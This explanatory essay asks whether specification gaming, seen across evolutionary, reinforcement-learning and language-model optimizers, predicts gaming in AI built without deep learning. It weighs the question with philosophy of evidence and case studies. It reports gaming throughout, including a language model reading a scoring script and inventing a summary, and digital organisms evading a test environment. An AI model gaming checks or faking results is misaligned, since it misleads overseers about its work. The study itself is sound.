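# What repeated specification gaming across different optimizers says about AI built without deep learning

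## What does the argument from recurrence claim?

Specification gaming is behaviour that meets the literal wording of an objective without producing the result its author wanted. *Specification gaming*, a 2020 post by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, compared it to a student who gets good marks by copying a classmate's homework but learns nothing. They had collected around 60 examples from AI research, some from programs evolved by simulated natural selection and others from game-playing agents. Researchers have since reported many more from large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots.

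If methods this different all end up gaming their objectives, perhaps any sufficiently strong method would, including ones nobody has invented yet. The argument from recurrence is that powerful AI would therefore be likely to game its objectives even if it were built without deep learning, the technique of training many-layered neural networks that nearly all leading systems now rely on.

### Scores, optimizers and what counts as gaming

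Designers can rarely measure what they want directly, so they write down a score that stands in for it, called a proxy objective. Examples are the number of tests a program passes, the distance a robot travels, or the rating a customer leaves. An optimizer is any procedure that searches for whatever scores highest on an objective.

Specification gaming requires a gap between the score and the goal. Skalse and colleagues formally defined this gap in 2022. As summarised in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a book-length introduction to the subject, their definition says that a reward function is hackable when optimizing it can decrease the true reward. According to the same summary, most practical reward functions are hackable to some degree. The definition covers only the objective, and an objective can have a flaw that no search ever finds. Gaming therefore also requires an optimizer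 strong or lucky enough to find the flaw.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as gaming if the developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on the evaluation function. A robot that falls over and earns nothing has failed without gaming, and a system that pleases its designers by scoring highly in a way nobody foresaw has not gamed anything either. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol and which surprised human experts. They put such welcome surprises on the same spectrum as unwelcome ones, and concede that they have no objective way to tell the two apart. Whether a case counts therefore depends partly on what its designers report having wanted, often after the fact, which makes any tally of cases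 imprecise.

The definition also excludes goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns to pursue an undesired goal even though its specification was correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes systems whose learned goal earns good scores in training but leads to bad performance in new situations. A future AI could go badly wrong in this way without gaming its specification.

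Many researchers use "reward hacking" as a synonym for specification gaming. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that others use the phrase only for exploits that arise while a system is training on a reward. A commenter replying to Byrnes in *Steve Byrnes's Shortform* objects to treating the terms as synonyms when discussing language models, because a language model takes its task from the user's prompt as well as from training. The objection has some force, since a chatbot that cheats on a user's test gets no reward for it at that moment. In its wide sense, "specification gaming" covers both exploits during training and cheating on a user's task.

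Most of the cases come from three families of optimizer. Evolutionary computation copies candidate solutions with random changes and keeps the ones that score best. GenProg, which repairs faulty software this way, once "fixed" a sorting routine by making it always return an empty list, which the test counted as sorted. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to get more of it. One agent, steering a boat in the racing game Coast Runners, went in circles to hit the same reward-giving blocks instead of finishing the race. Language models first learn to predict text and then usually go through further training that rewards good answers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, asked to summarise an article whose file was empty, read the scoring script, found that it checked only the format, and invented a summary.

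The three families overlap, so three is a convenient count but probably too high. Developers train most current language models partly by reinforcement learning, and modern reinforcement learning mostly trains neural networks. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, runs an evolutionary search in which a language model proposes the changes to the code. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), reward hacking is common in many reinforcement-learning and evolutionary systems and is a frequent failure in AlphaEvolve experiments.

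### The argument in steps

1. Specification gaming has appeared under several unlike optimizers.
2. So its cause is probably not peculiar to any one of them.
3. So an optimizer that nobody has invented yet would probably game its objectives too.

The argument's first premise, that specification gaming has recurred across different optimizers, is documented, though people can dispute how different those optimizers are. The rest of the argument is inference, and it can fail in two places.

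When several kinds of optimizer game their specifications, a flaw peculiar to one of them is no longer a good explanation, but this does not by itself show that a new kind of optimizer would do the same. Suppose diners fall ill at three restaurants in one week. The outbreaks might be unrelated, in which case we can infer nothing from them about a fourth restaurant. Or the three might share a supplier, in which case the fourth is at risk only if it buys from the same place. Similarly, gaming might have separate causes that produce superficially similar results: evolved creatures might exploit bugs in a simulator while language models repeat tricks from human writing. Or it might have a cause that all the optimizers studied so far share and a new one might lack.

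Confirmation theory, the branch of philosophy that studies how evidence supports hypotheses, deals with how much the variety of the sources should increase confidence.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and simulated organisms. Its abstract suggests that evolutionary surprise "may indeed be a universal property of all complex evolving systems". This is similar to the argument from recurrence but not quite the same, because gaming is only one kind of surprise. The paper sorts its anecdotes into four groups, and only the first two are gaming: badly specified fitness functions (the scores that evolution selects on), exploited bugs, legitimate solutions better than anyone expected, and resemblances to biology. The suggestion also covers only evolving systems, those with replication, variation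 and selection, so it does not extend to a language model or a method of some wholly new design. The paper does connect its anecdotes to worries about badly chosen rewards elsewhere in AI, but it presents them as further examples of a known difficulty and makes no forecast.

### Why a change of paradigm matters

Most research on specification gaming now studies deep learning systems, and most plans for handling it assume that such systems will stay at the frontier. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) states this assumption explicitly. The company's researchers expect the current way of building AI to continue, partly because no mature alternative shows comparable promise and partly because the existing approach has a head start in expertise and investment. If a new paradigm displaced it, they write, many of the plans in the document would no longer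 be appropriate, and they would have to fundamentally reconsider their approach.

The blog post *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* (2025) says "we might be back at square one" if someone built a capable system on symbolic AI, with no deep learning model in it, though it calls that outcome unlikely.

If specification gaming is specific to deep learning, a change of paradigm might remove it and make much current research on it unnecessary. If it comes from optimization in general, today's findings about when and why it happens should still apply after such a change. Some of today's remedies, however, rely on reading the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers, and they would not work on a system that writes no such reasoning. So even if the argument from recurrence is right, new countermeasures may be needed.

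### What the forecast says

The argument's conclusion is a forecast that a transformative AI built without deep learning would game its objectives unless specific countermeasures were taken. A transformative AI is one that would affect society on the scale of the industrial revolution. The other terms need narrower definitions, because loose readings make the forecast trivial or impossible to check.

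"Without deep learning" means that the system's main abilities do not come from trained deep neural networks. A rough test is whether the finished system would keep most of its ability if every such network were removed. AlphaEvolve fails this test because a language model writes its code changes. A system that runs without language models passes, even if they helped engineers design it. Google DeepMind's researchers draw the line differently, defining the current paradigm by the scaling of computation and data, the use of learning and search to turn these into capability, and algorithms that make the process more efficient. Deep learning is central to their examples but is not part of this definition. A huge program-search system with no neural network could therefore continue their paradigm and still fall under the forecast.

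The phrase "game its objectives" includes the two conditions given above, so neither plain failure nor goal misgeneralization would make the forecast come true. The forecast also assumes the system has an objective. Lehman and colleagues describe a style of digital evolution with no explicit fitness function, in which programs compete for resources and the fittest persist. If a successor to deep learning worked entirely like that, with nobody scoring it on anything, the forecast would not apply to it.

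The forecast concerns what happens when competent people do normal work without taking specific countermeasures against gaming. A specific countermeasure is best read narrowly, as a step that designers take to prevent gaming they have seen or expect, such as patching a test after a program has exploited it or training a system against known exploits. Ordinary diligence in choosing a score does not qualify. If it did, every system that behaved well would be an exception, and no observation could count against the forecast. Real developers will probably guard against gaming because they have read the same literature, so the forecast could be true even if the finished system never games anything in public.

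The argument also has a weak form, in which gaming happens at least once during the system's development, and a strong form, in which gaming is frequent or its consequences are serious enough to matter.

The weak form can hold even if gaming is rare without neural networks, as long as the rate is not too low for the number of objectives. Anyone building a transformative AI would score it on a great many objectives. If there were 500, each with an independent 1% chance of producing a gamed solution, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. These figures are invented, and the result depends on them. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance drops to about 39%, and reaching 99% would take about 5,000 objectives. A single well-documented case shows that the rate is above zero, and a few cases from separate projects make a tiny rate hard to believe. Further cases after that add little.

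The strong form depends on how often gaming occurs and how much damage it does, and collections of anecdotes are poor evidence on both. Lehman and colleagues chose their anecdotes from 90 submissions and describe the result as a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody submitted the runs in which evolution did what the experimenter wanted. Lehman and colleagues judge that a gap between the intended and actual selection criteria is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises its practitioners, but this only compares gaming with other surprises and gives no rate per experiment. Krakovna and colleagues' list has the same limitation. Supporting the strong form requires studies that count attempts as well as exploits, and an explanation of why the rate in one kind of system should resemble the rate in another.

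### Three explanations of the recurrence

Everything then turns on why gaming recurs. Three explanations compete, and each has a letter for short.

- The general explanation (G): gaming follows from strong search against an imperfect objective, whatever the optimizer.
- The shared-habits explanation (S): gaming follows from the way today's researchers write and test objectives.
- The network-specific explanation (D): gaming follows from something particular to trained neural networks.

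Researchers rarely argue for one of these explanations by name, but some of their conclusions lean clearly towards one. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) conclude that their results suggest gaming is "a structural consequence of optimizing proxy objectives with capable models". That is close to the general explanation, though they studied only language models. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues are nearer to the network-specific explanation. They describe gaming as a fundamental challenge that arises from the reinforcement learning developers use to teach models to reason. However, they make no claim about other kinds of systems, and the same training could in principle produce gaming for entirely general reasons.

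Krakovna and colleagues attribute gaming to misspecification of the task "rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm". That counts against the network-specific explanation but fits both the general explanation and the one based on experimenters' habits. They add that a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss, which supports the general explanation. Lehman and colleagues observe that experimenters often overestimate how well a numerical measure captures the success they have in mind, which seems to fit the explanation based on habits.

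The general and shared-habits explanations are easy to confuse because both involve a faulty objective, but they differ on whether better practice would fix it. If habits are to blame, careful people with better tests could write objectives that hold up under strong search. If the general explanation is right, care only delays the problem until a stronger optimizer finds another loophole. The anecdotes in Lehman and colleagues' collection give some support to each explanation. Some experimenters patched the objective and got what they wanted, while others patched it and exposed another loophole.

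The argument from recurrence has to rule out the network-specific explanation, because the forecast would have no support if that explanation were true. GenProg also games its objective, though it evolves program code and contains no trained neural network, so neural networks cannot be the only cause. A more modest version of the explanation is still possible, in which other optimizers game their objectives but neural networks do so far more often or in more damaging ways. That version is compatible with the weak form of the forecast but could undermine the strong form.

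The shared-habits explanation is harder to rule out, because adding optimizer families provides very little evidence against it. People wrote the objectives in all three families, often under similar pressures and with similar kinds of test, so the recurrence is about as likely if those habits caused the gaming as it is if the general explanation is right. The forecast could still come true without a general law, because if the builders of a successor kept today's habits, their system would game its objectives for the same reasons as before. A defender of the forecast can therefore either show that gaming persists when people write objectives in very different ways, or give reasons to think the habits would outlast the change of paradigm.

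## When does agreement between different sources count for more than repetition?

Scientists often rule out rival explanations by producing the same result in a different way, and philosophers' standard example is Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown put pollen grains in water and saw through a microscope that they kept moving. As Schupbach recounts in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, Brown first checked that currents and evaporation were not moving the grains. He then suspected something peculiar to his sample, which came from the wildflower *Clarkia pulchella* and had unusually large, cylindrical grains, but pollen from other plants also moved, whatever its shape. Another possible cause was a sexual drive in pollen, or a vital force in all living matter. Brown then tested powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and those particles moved too.

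Over the following decades other experimenters varied the liquid, the container, the lighting and the way of suspending the particles, and the motion continued each time. It did depend on the size of the particles and the temperature of the liquid. Albert Einstein's 1905 work explained these results, since molecules too small to see would jostle any small enough particle. In 1913 the physicist Jean Perrin reviewed the experiments and concluded that the motion must come from inside the liquid.

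If Brown had looked at a thousand more grains of *Clarkia* pollen instead of testing other materials, he would have become more certain that they moved but learned almost nothing about why. The argument from recurrence depends on agreement between optimizers working like Brown's change of materials, so it matters why his later experiments counted for more than repetition. Many philosophers have answered that the experiments were unlikely to all be wrong at once. Schupbach argues that each one ruled out a rival explanation.

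### Sources that go wrong independently

Philosophers of science call a result robust when many different methods lead to it. In the nineteenth century, William Whewell called such agreement the "consilience of inductions" (Stegenga and Menon, *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, 2017). An induction here is an inference from particular observations to a general claim, and consilience occurs when inductions from different kinds of facts arrive at the same claim.

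The biologist Richard Levins gave the idea its best-known slogan in 1966 when he wrote, "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies." The lies are the simplifications in biologists' models of complicated systems. Levins advised studying a problem with several models that simplify in different ways but share one biological assumption. If they all give similar results, the result probably depends on the shared assumption and not on any one simplification.

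The philosopher William Wimsatt quantified the benefit of independent sources. If n independent sources are each wrong with probability p, they are all wrong with probability pⁿ. Three sources that are each wrong a fifth of the time are all wrong together 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. The probability that an agreed result is false also depends on how often all three are right, which is 0.8³ = 51.2% of the time. If each source can only answer yes or no, and both answers were equally likely to be correct at the start, a unanimous answer is wrong in about 0.8 cases out of 52, or 1.5%.

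The calculation depends on reliability independence, which means that learning that one source misleads gives no reason to think another does. If there is also a 10% chance of a flaw that misleads all three sources, the probability that all three are wrong rises from 0.8% to 10.7%. Adding a thousand more sources with the same flaw could not bring it below 10%.

Flaws shared by different methods can be hard to see. In the 1950s and 1960s, cell biologists reported a new structure inside bacteria, the mesosome. According to Stegenga and Menon, one of its main proponents had seen it with both electron and light microscopes, after fixing the cells in several ways, and apparently in living bacteria too. Biochemists purified mesosomes and tested them in several species. Partly because of new ways of fixing bacteria, most scientists eventually decided that mesosomes were an artifact.

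Stegenga and Menon distinguish two meanings of independent evidence. Evidence is ontically independent when it relies on different materials, assumptions or theories. It is conditionally independent when, once we know whether the hypothesis is true, learning one piece of evidence doesn't change the probability of the other. Only conditional independence guarantees that two findings that each support a hypothesis will support it more strongly together. It lets us multiply their likelihood ratios, which measure how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For example, two conditionally independent findings with ratios of 3 and 4 have a combined ratio of 12. Findings from very different equipment may not be conditionally independent, and in some cases they can support a hypothesis less together than one of them does alone.

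Agreement between sources counts for less when they share assumptions that might well be false. They can safely share assumptions that nobody seriously doubts, as two microscopes do when both rely on wave optics.

### A model of unreliable sources

All this seems to support the variety-of-evidence thesis, the view that, other things equal, more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly. The philosopher John Earman called it a truism of scientific method in 1992, as Landes (2020) notes in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*. About a decade later, Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann built a probability model of scientific testing in which the thesis sometimes fails.

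In their model, an unreliable source gives a positive report with some fixed probability, whether or not the hypothesis is true. In the simplest version, a reliable source is always right about the hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis starts at even odds, each source has a 0.2 chance of being reliable, and an unreliable source gives a positive report 20% of the time. Two positive reports from one source then raise the probability of the hypothesis to about 0.88, while one from each of two separate sources raises it to only about 0.84. An unreliable source would give two positive reports only 4% of the time, so a second positive report is strong evidence that the source is reliable. When the reports come from separate sources, there is weaker evidence that either source is reliable.

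François Claveau objected in 2013 that unreliable instruments rarely give random reports. A thermometer that reads too high today will probably read too high tomorrow. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier kept most of Bovens and Hartmann's model but made an unreliable source systematically biased, so that it always gives the same report.

- The hypothesis is either true or false.
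- A testable consequence is something that should be more likely to hold if the hypothesis is true. It holds with probability p if the hypothesis is true and with probability q if it is false, where p is greater than q.
- A report is what a source gives about a consequence, either positive or negative.
- Reliability is whether the source tracks the truth. A source is reliable with probability r, and a reliable source gives a positive report exactly when the consequence holds. If a source is unreliable, there is a probability α (alpha) that it is stuck on positive reports, and otherwise it is stuck on negative ones.

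The probability that a source is stuck on positive is therefore α(1 − r), or b. Two reports can concern the same consequence or different ones and come from the same source or different ones, which gives four structures. For each structure, L is the probability of two positive reports if the hypothesis is false, divided by their probability if it is true. L is the inverse of the usual likelihood ratio, so a lower L means stronger support. If the hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.5, its probability after both reports is 1/(1 + L).

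The last two columns work through two examples, both with r = 0.5 and α = 0.5, so that b = 0.25. (The letters A to D here have no connection with the letters for the explanations of gaming.)

| Structure | Consequence | Source | L | Probability if p = 0.9, q = 0.3 | Probability if p = 0.5, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | same | same | (qr + b) / (pr + b) | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| B | same | separate | (qr² + 2qrb + b²) / (pr² + 2prb + b²) | 0.71 | 0.74 |
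| C | different | same | (q²r + b) / (p²r + b) | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| D | different | separate | (qr + b)² / (pr + b)² | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The formulas come from listing the ways to get two positive reports. In structure A, either the source is reliable and the consequence holds, or the source is stuck on positive. These have probabilities pr and b if the hypothesis is true, and qr and b if it is false. In structure B, each of the two sources can be reliable or stuck, so the formula has terms for both being reliable, one of each, and both being stuck. In structure C, a reliable source gives two positive reports only if both consequences hold, which has probability p² if the hypothesis is true and q² if it is false. In structure D, the two reports are fully separate, so the probability of a single positive report is squared.

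With p = 0.9 and q = 0.3, the thesis holds. The least varied structure, A, gives 0.64 and the most varied, D, gives 0.75, with the other two in between. In structure A, a single report would also give 0.64, because a source that is either always right or always stuck gives the same report each time it is asked the same question.

With p = 0.5 and q = 0.1, the thesis fails. Testing two different consequences with one source (structure C) gives a probability of 0.60, while testing the same consequence twice with that source (structure A) gives 0.63. In structure C, the second report lowers the probability from the 0.63 that one report alone would give.

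This happens because each positive report makes it more likely that the source is biased. Even if the hypothesis is true and the source is reliable, both consequences hold only a quarter of the time (0.5²), whereas a source stuck on positive always gives two positive reports. The probability that the source is stuck therefore rises from 0.25 before any reports to 0.63 after one and 0.79 after two. In the first example this probability also rises, but more slowly, and the evidence for the hypothesis outweighs it. This is because both consequences hold 81% of the time in that example if the hypothesis is true and only 9% if it is false.

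Claveau and Grenier prove that in this model separate sources always give stronger support than a shared source, as long as the number of consequences tested stays the same. More varied evidence can give weaker support only when the variety comes from testing more consequences and p + q is less than 1, meaning that a consequence is more likely to be absent when the hypothesis is false than present when it is true. Tests for gaming may well be like this, because even if every strong optimizer games some objectives, a given experiment may not catch it.

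Testing a second consequence weakens the support in 28% of the possible combinations of p, q, r and α when the source is shared, and in 18% when the sources are separate. These percentages count every combination equally, so they don't measure how often real scientists would run into the problem. Even when a source has a 75% chance of being reliable, a second positive report about a new consequence can lower the probability of the hypothesis, from 0.79 to 0.67 in one of Claveau and Grenier's examples.

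### How much of the thesis survives

The four structures are extremes, since real sources usually share some weaknesses and not others. Two laboratories may use different apparatus but rely on the same doubtful background theory. Claveau measured degrees of independence between the extremes and found that making sources slightly more independent can weaken the support they give. Using the same measure, Claveau and Grenier later found that such failures can occur however likely the sources are to be reliable. They concluded that the thesis is at best a rule of thumb with many exceptions.

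Landes found that this measure produces negative probabilities for some settings. For example, if a source has a 2.5% chance of being reliable and an unreliable one is 90% likely to be stuck on positive, then at one intermediate degree of independence the probability that one source is reliable and the other is stuck on positive is about −0.03%. Landes proposed a simpler measure that varies linearly from fully shared to fully separate sources. With this measure, intermediate degrees of independence cause no failures beyond those already present at the extremes.

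This only partly rescues the thesis. Landes acknowledges that the failures Bovens and Hartmann found remain. His calculations also leave out testable consequences, so they do not affect the case in which structure A beats structure C. That case compares two extremes and uses no measure of intermediate independence.

Another reply concerns the kinds of error that a model allows. *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, by Osimani and Landes, uses a model in which even reliable sources make random errors, as ordinary medical studies do. A biased source, such as a study whose sponsor wants a favourable answer, gives positive reports more often than a reliable one, but its reports still depend partly on the truth. In this model, the variety of evidence thesis fails when a positive report from the biased source is better evidence than one from the reliable source.

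Repeating one study can be better than running two separate ones. Suppose a reliable study detects a real effect 80% of the time and reports a false one 5% of the time, a ratio of 16 to 1. Suppose a biased study always detects a real effect and reports a false one 6% of the time, a ratio of nearly 17 to 1. A positive report from the biased study is then slightly better evidence, which gives repetition a tiny advantage over separate studies. If the biased study reported false effects 10% of the time, separate studies would be better.

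Osimani and Landes say that the thesis fails for opposite reasons in different models. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, repeated agreement makes the source more likely to be reliable. In Osimani and Landes's own model, it makes the source more likely to be biased, which helps because the biased source is more informative. So we can't judge how much a second agreeing source adds without some view of how the sources go wrong.

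In Claveau and Grenier's model, replacing one shared source with two separate ones always strengthens the evidence, while using one doubtful source to test something new may not. If a single mistake by the experimenters could produce gaming under every optimizer, adding optimizers is like running more tests with that one source, so it may not strengthen the argument from recurrence.

### Diversity as the removal of rivals

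Schupbach thinks probabilistic independence is the wrong way to describe what scientists look for when they vary their methods. His main evidence is that Brown's and Perrin's experiments, which everyone counts as good examples, were not independent in any of the usual senses.

In the simplest sense, two results are independent if one does not affect the probability of the other. Seeing particles move in water makes it more likely that they will move in alcohol, since the two experiments share almost everything else, so these results are not independent. The reliability of such experiments is not independent either. If the experiments with pollen in water misled us because of the way Brown suspended the particles, those with minerals in water probably did too.

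A third proposal is that each result should support the hypothesis equally strongly whether or not we already know the others. This also fits the history badly, because someone who has already seen several kinds of pollen move learns much less from the next kind. Requiring conditional independence doesn't help either. If a vital force caused the motion instead of molecules, motion in one kind of pollen would make motion in another much more likely.

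Schupbach argues that even partial independence is too much to require, since some of these experiments are nowhere near independent and making them more so would not obviously have improved them. They were nearly identical except for one difference that mattered.

His alternative is eliminative diversity, in which evidence is varied to the extent that each new item rules out a rival explanation that earlier items had not ruled out. Five conditions define a successful step, where H is the hypothesis a scientist wants to support and H′ is a rival.

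1. Past detections: one or more methods have already produced the result.
2. Success: H explains those detections, and so does H′.
3. Competition: H and H′ cannot both be true, or else accepting H′ leaves H with nothing more to explain.
4. Discrimination: there is a new method for which H would strongly explain getting the result again and H′ would strongly explain not getting it.
5. New detection: the new method does produce the result.

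In Brown's case, the past detection is the motion of pollen. H is that molecules in the liquid push the particles, and H′ is that a vital force in living matter moves them. Both could be true, but anyone who accepts one no longer needs the other to explain the pollen. Powdered stone discriminates between them because molecules would move it and a vital force would not, and Brown saw it move.

To make "strongly explain" precise, Schupbach uses a measure that he developed with Jan Sprenger. The power of a hypothesis h to explain a result e is

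[P(h given e) − P(h given not e)] / [P(h given e) + P(h given not e)].

The measure runs from −1 to 1, and is 0 when h makes no difference to whether e happens. Discrimination requires a value near 1 when h is H and e is the new result, and also when h is H′ and e is the absence of that result. Together with the success condition, this makes the new result almost certain if H is true and almost impossible if H′ is true, so observing it all but rules out H′.

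How much H then gains depends on how plausible H′ was and how well it fitted the earlier evidence. Suppose that after the early experiments H has probability 0.3, H′ has 0.5, and all other explanations together have 0.2. A new result that rules out H′, and is equally likely under H and the other explanations, raises H to 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If H′ had started at only 0.05, and the other explanations at 0.65, ruling it out would raise H to just 0.32. A result that is equally likely under all the explanations leaves H at 0.3, even if it came from a very different method.

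The example also shows a limit of elimination. Removing H′ doubles the probability of H, but it also doubles the probability of the other explanations, including any that nobody has thought of, from 0.2 to 0.4. Elimination makes a strong case for H only when the remaining rivals are few or implausible. Perrin's case was strong because experimenters had spent about 80 years ruling out rival explanations.

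Schupbach's formal results also assume near-certainty, and few experiments on AI systems will be that clear-cut. A new case may be fairly unlikely under a rival explanation but not almost impossible. The likelihood ratio between the two explanations then measures how much the case weakens the rival.

### What the confirmed hypothesis has to do

Schupbach applies his account to models as well as experiments. If several predator-prey models make different false assumptions but behave the same way, each new model shows that some assumption of an earlier one was not responsible for the behavior. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts the account for Brownian motion but argues that it cannot cover a large and important class of models.

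Her objection starts from a difference in what scientists want to confirm. Perrin wanted to confirm that molecules move the particles, and that hypothesis itself explains the experimental results. Suppose instead that several epidemic models all predict that an intervention will wipe out a disease. Scientists want to confirm that it will do so in the real world, but a fact about the real world cannot by itself explain what happens inside a model. Schupbach's account therefore requires a hypothesis that explains why the models agree, and support for that hypothesis must also support the claim about the real world.

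Harris finds only one good candidate explanation, which is that the intervention will work and it is no accident that the models are all adequate for showing this. Similarly, your weight and the fact that the scale works together explain the number on a bathroom scale.

The difficulty comes when the models make incompatible assumptions, as climate models do about clouds. If a scientist believes that at most one of two models can be adequate, the candidate hypothesis has probability zero. If the scientist believes that the difference between the models does not matter, both are bound to give the same result, and no rival hypothesis would lead anyone to expect the second model to disagree. Harris says that a scientist who is unsure which belief is right has the same problem, since there will be either no usable hypothesis or no usable rival.

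She illustrates this with a murder investigation. In Room A at most one person saw the crime, so if several people name the same suspect, it can't be because they all saw it. Their agreement should still make the detective more confident, because the more people agree, the more likely it is that the real witness is among them. In Room B either everyone saw the crime or nobody did, and they have all promised to give the same answer, so after hearing from one person the detective learns nothing by asking the others.

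The argument about the unsure scientist seems too hasty. Someone who does not know whether an assumption about clouds matters gives some probability to both models being adequate, and some to the first result being an artifact of its cloud assumption. These are a hypothesis and a rival in Schupbach's sense, and a second model with a different cloud assumption would help tell them apart. If that is right, the problem affects only scientists who are already sure whether the assumption matters. But Harris's two conditions do not depend on the argument about the unsure scientist, and they apply well beyond models.

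### Which rival does a new case of gaming remove?

Recorded cases of gaming are things that real programs did, so the problem of incompatible models does not arise for them directly. The two conditions still apply because the forecast is about an AI that nobody has built. A claim about that AI cannot explain why GenProg, years earlier, made a sorting routine return an empty list. The recorded cases can therefore support the forecast only through a hypothesis that explains them and also implies something about the unbuilt AI.

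The general explanation meets both conditions if the new AI searches hard against an imperfect objective, and the shared-habits explanation meets them if the habits last. The network-specific explanation meets only the first. One could also argue, as the detective does in Room A, that examining more kinds of optimizer makes it more likely that one of them resembles the successor to deep learning. But that requires some reason to think the kinds examined so far are a fair sample of what could come next.

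A new case of gaming counts against any explanation that would have led us to expect no gaming there. Another chatbot cheating on a coding test rules out nothing, because all the explanations allow for it. GenProg has no neural network, so its gaming rules out the strict version of the network-specific explanation. However, this strengthens both the shared-habits explanation and the general one.

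Ruling out the shared-habits explanation would take a case of gaming in which people wrote and tested the objective without those habits. The optimizer would not need to be new, just as Brown's later experiments were nearly the same as his first. A familiar algorithm with a carefully written objective could rule out a rival explanation that would survive tests of a dozen unusual algorithms with careless objectives.

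Each case must also have been able to turn out the other way. A list that includes only examples of gaming resembles Room B, since its entries will agree however common or rare gaming is. Such a list can rule out the rival claim that some kind of system never games its objectives, but not the claim that it rarely does.

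## Which recorded cases of gaming differ enough to count separately?

By Schupbach's standard, most recorded cases of gaming are repeats. If one simulated creature earns a high walking score by growing tall and toppling over, a second creature that does the same adds little evidence, just as a second *Clarkia* pollen grain added little for Brown.

Whether a case counts separately usually depends on four facts: which procedure did the searching, what it searched over, who wrote the score, and what happened when people repaired the score. The first two are easy to confuse. An evolutionary algorithm can search over lens shapes, with no neural network involved, or over the connection strengths in a network. Only a search without a network, like the one over lenses, can show that gaming does not need one. The well-known creatures that Karl Sims evolved in 1994 are less clear evidence because small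 neural networks controlled their joints.

### Evolution against a physics model

William Punch worked with physicists to search for new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms using an evolutionary algorithm. They hoped to find something like a buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon. The physicists supplied the energy model used for scoring, which Lehman and colleagues describe as well vetted. The algorithm reached very low energies by putting every atom at the same point in space. The physicists asked why it had violated the laws of physics, and the team asked why the physics model had allowed this. After a patch stopped atoms from overlapping, the next run again scored very well by breaking a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

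GenProg had already shown that gaming does not need a neural network. The carbon case adds a score written by physicists, for physics. That bears on a narrow version of the shared-habits explanation, which blames AI researchers in particular because they may write a score quickly for an experiment and check it lightly.

A broader version of that explanation still holds. The physicists had presumably checked their model against plausible arrangements of carbon atoms, and they had no reason to test it on a pile of atoms in one spot. Marc Schoenauer had similar trouble when he tried to infer the layout of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions. He scored candidate layouts by a standard criterion in geology, and evolution produced chaotic heaps of many-sided rocks that scored very well but that an expert dismissed at once. Lehman and colleagues conclude that such scores leave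 out knowledge that experts take for granted. Leaving it out could be a human habit, common to physicists, geologists and programmers.

The failed patch weakly supports the general explanation, which predicts that a repaired score will fail again. But it is only one patch, the participants told the story years later, and the physicists stopped after the second failure.

Charles Ofria was studying how digital organisms, programs that copy themselves and compete, cope with high mutation rates. To do this, he needed to stop them from evolving faster replication. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed flat for a while and then started to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved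 to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so the test never flagged them.

Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. Some tasks sped up replication, and the organisms evolved to perform these only part of the time. An organism that did a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and its descendants could still benefit from the task. Ofria solved the problem on his third attempt by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

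The third measure worked because it tracked the quantity Ofria cared about directly, instead of sampling it in a separate test environment. This is roughly what we would expect under the shared-habits explanation, since a careful person eventually wrote a rule that the organisms could not get around. A defender of the general explanation can reply that a larger or longer-running population might have found a way, though nobody appears to have tested this.

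### Program repair, where researchers counted

Automated program repair is one of the few areas where researchers have gone back and counted how often gaming happens. GenProg scores each version of a faulty program by how many tests it passes, and its empty list was one of several tricks. In a related experiment, one evolved program deleted the files that held the correct answers, and the scoring code then gave every program full marks. When experimenters capped the processor time a program could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever.

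GenProg's developers reported fixes for 55 of 105 defects in large, widely used programs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, reran the 414 patches behind that claim and compared the patched programs' outputs with the correct ones. The patches fell into three groups.

- 304 failed at least one of the tests that GenProg had supposedly passed.
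- 105 passed every test but did not fix the defect.
- 5 were correct. Between them they fixed 2 defects.

The 304 came from two programs with flawed tests. For libtiff, which handles image files, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only whether the program exited with code 0, which normally means success, and ignored the image it produced. For PHP, a programming language, the script that tested each patch was itself written in PHP and ran on the patched version. A patch that broke PHP badly enough could crash the script, and GenProg would record the crash as a pass.

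Most of the 110 patches that passed the tests were hardly repairs. In 104 of them, the change amounted to a single deletion or one added line that made the program leave a piece of code early. Typically, one test triggered a bug in a feature that no other test used, so a patch could pass every test by removing the feature. One patch to libtiff removed a faulty check on the size of a number, which reopened a security hole that let a remote attacker run code of their choosing.

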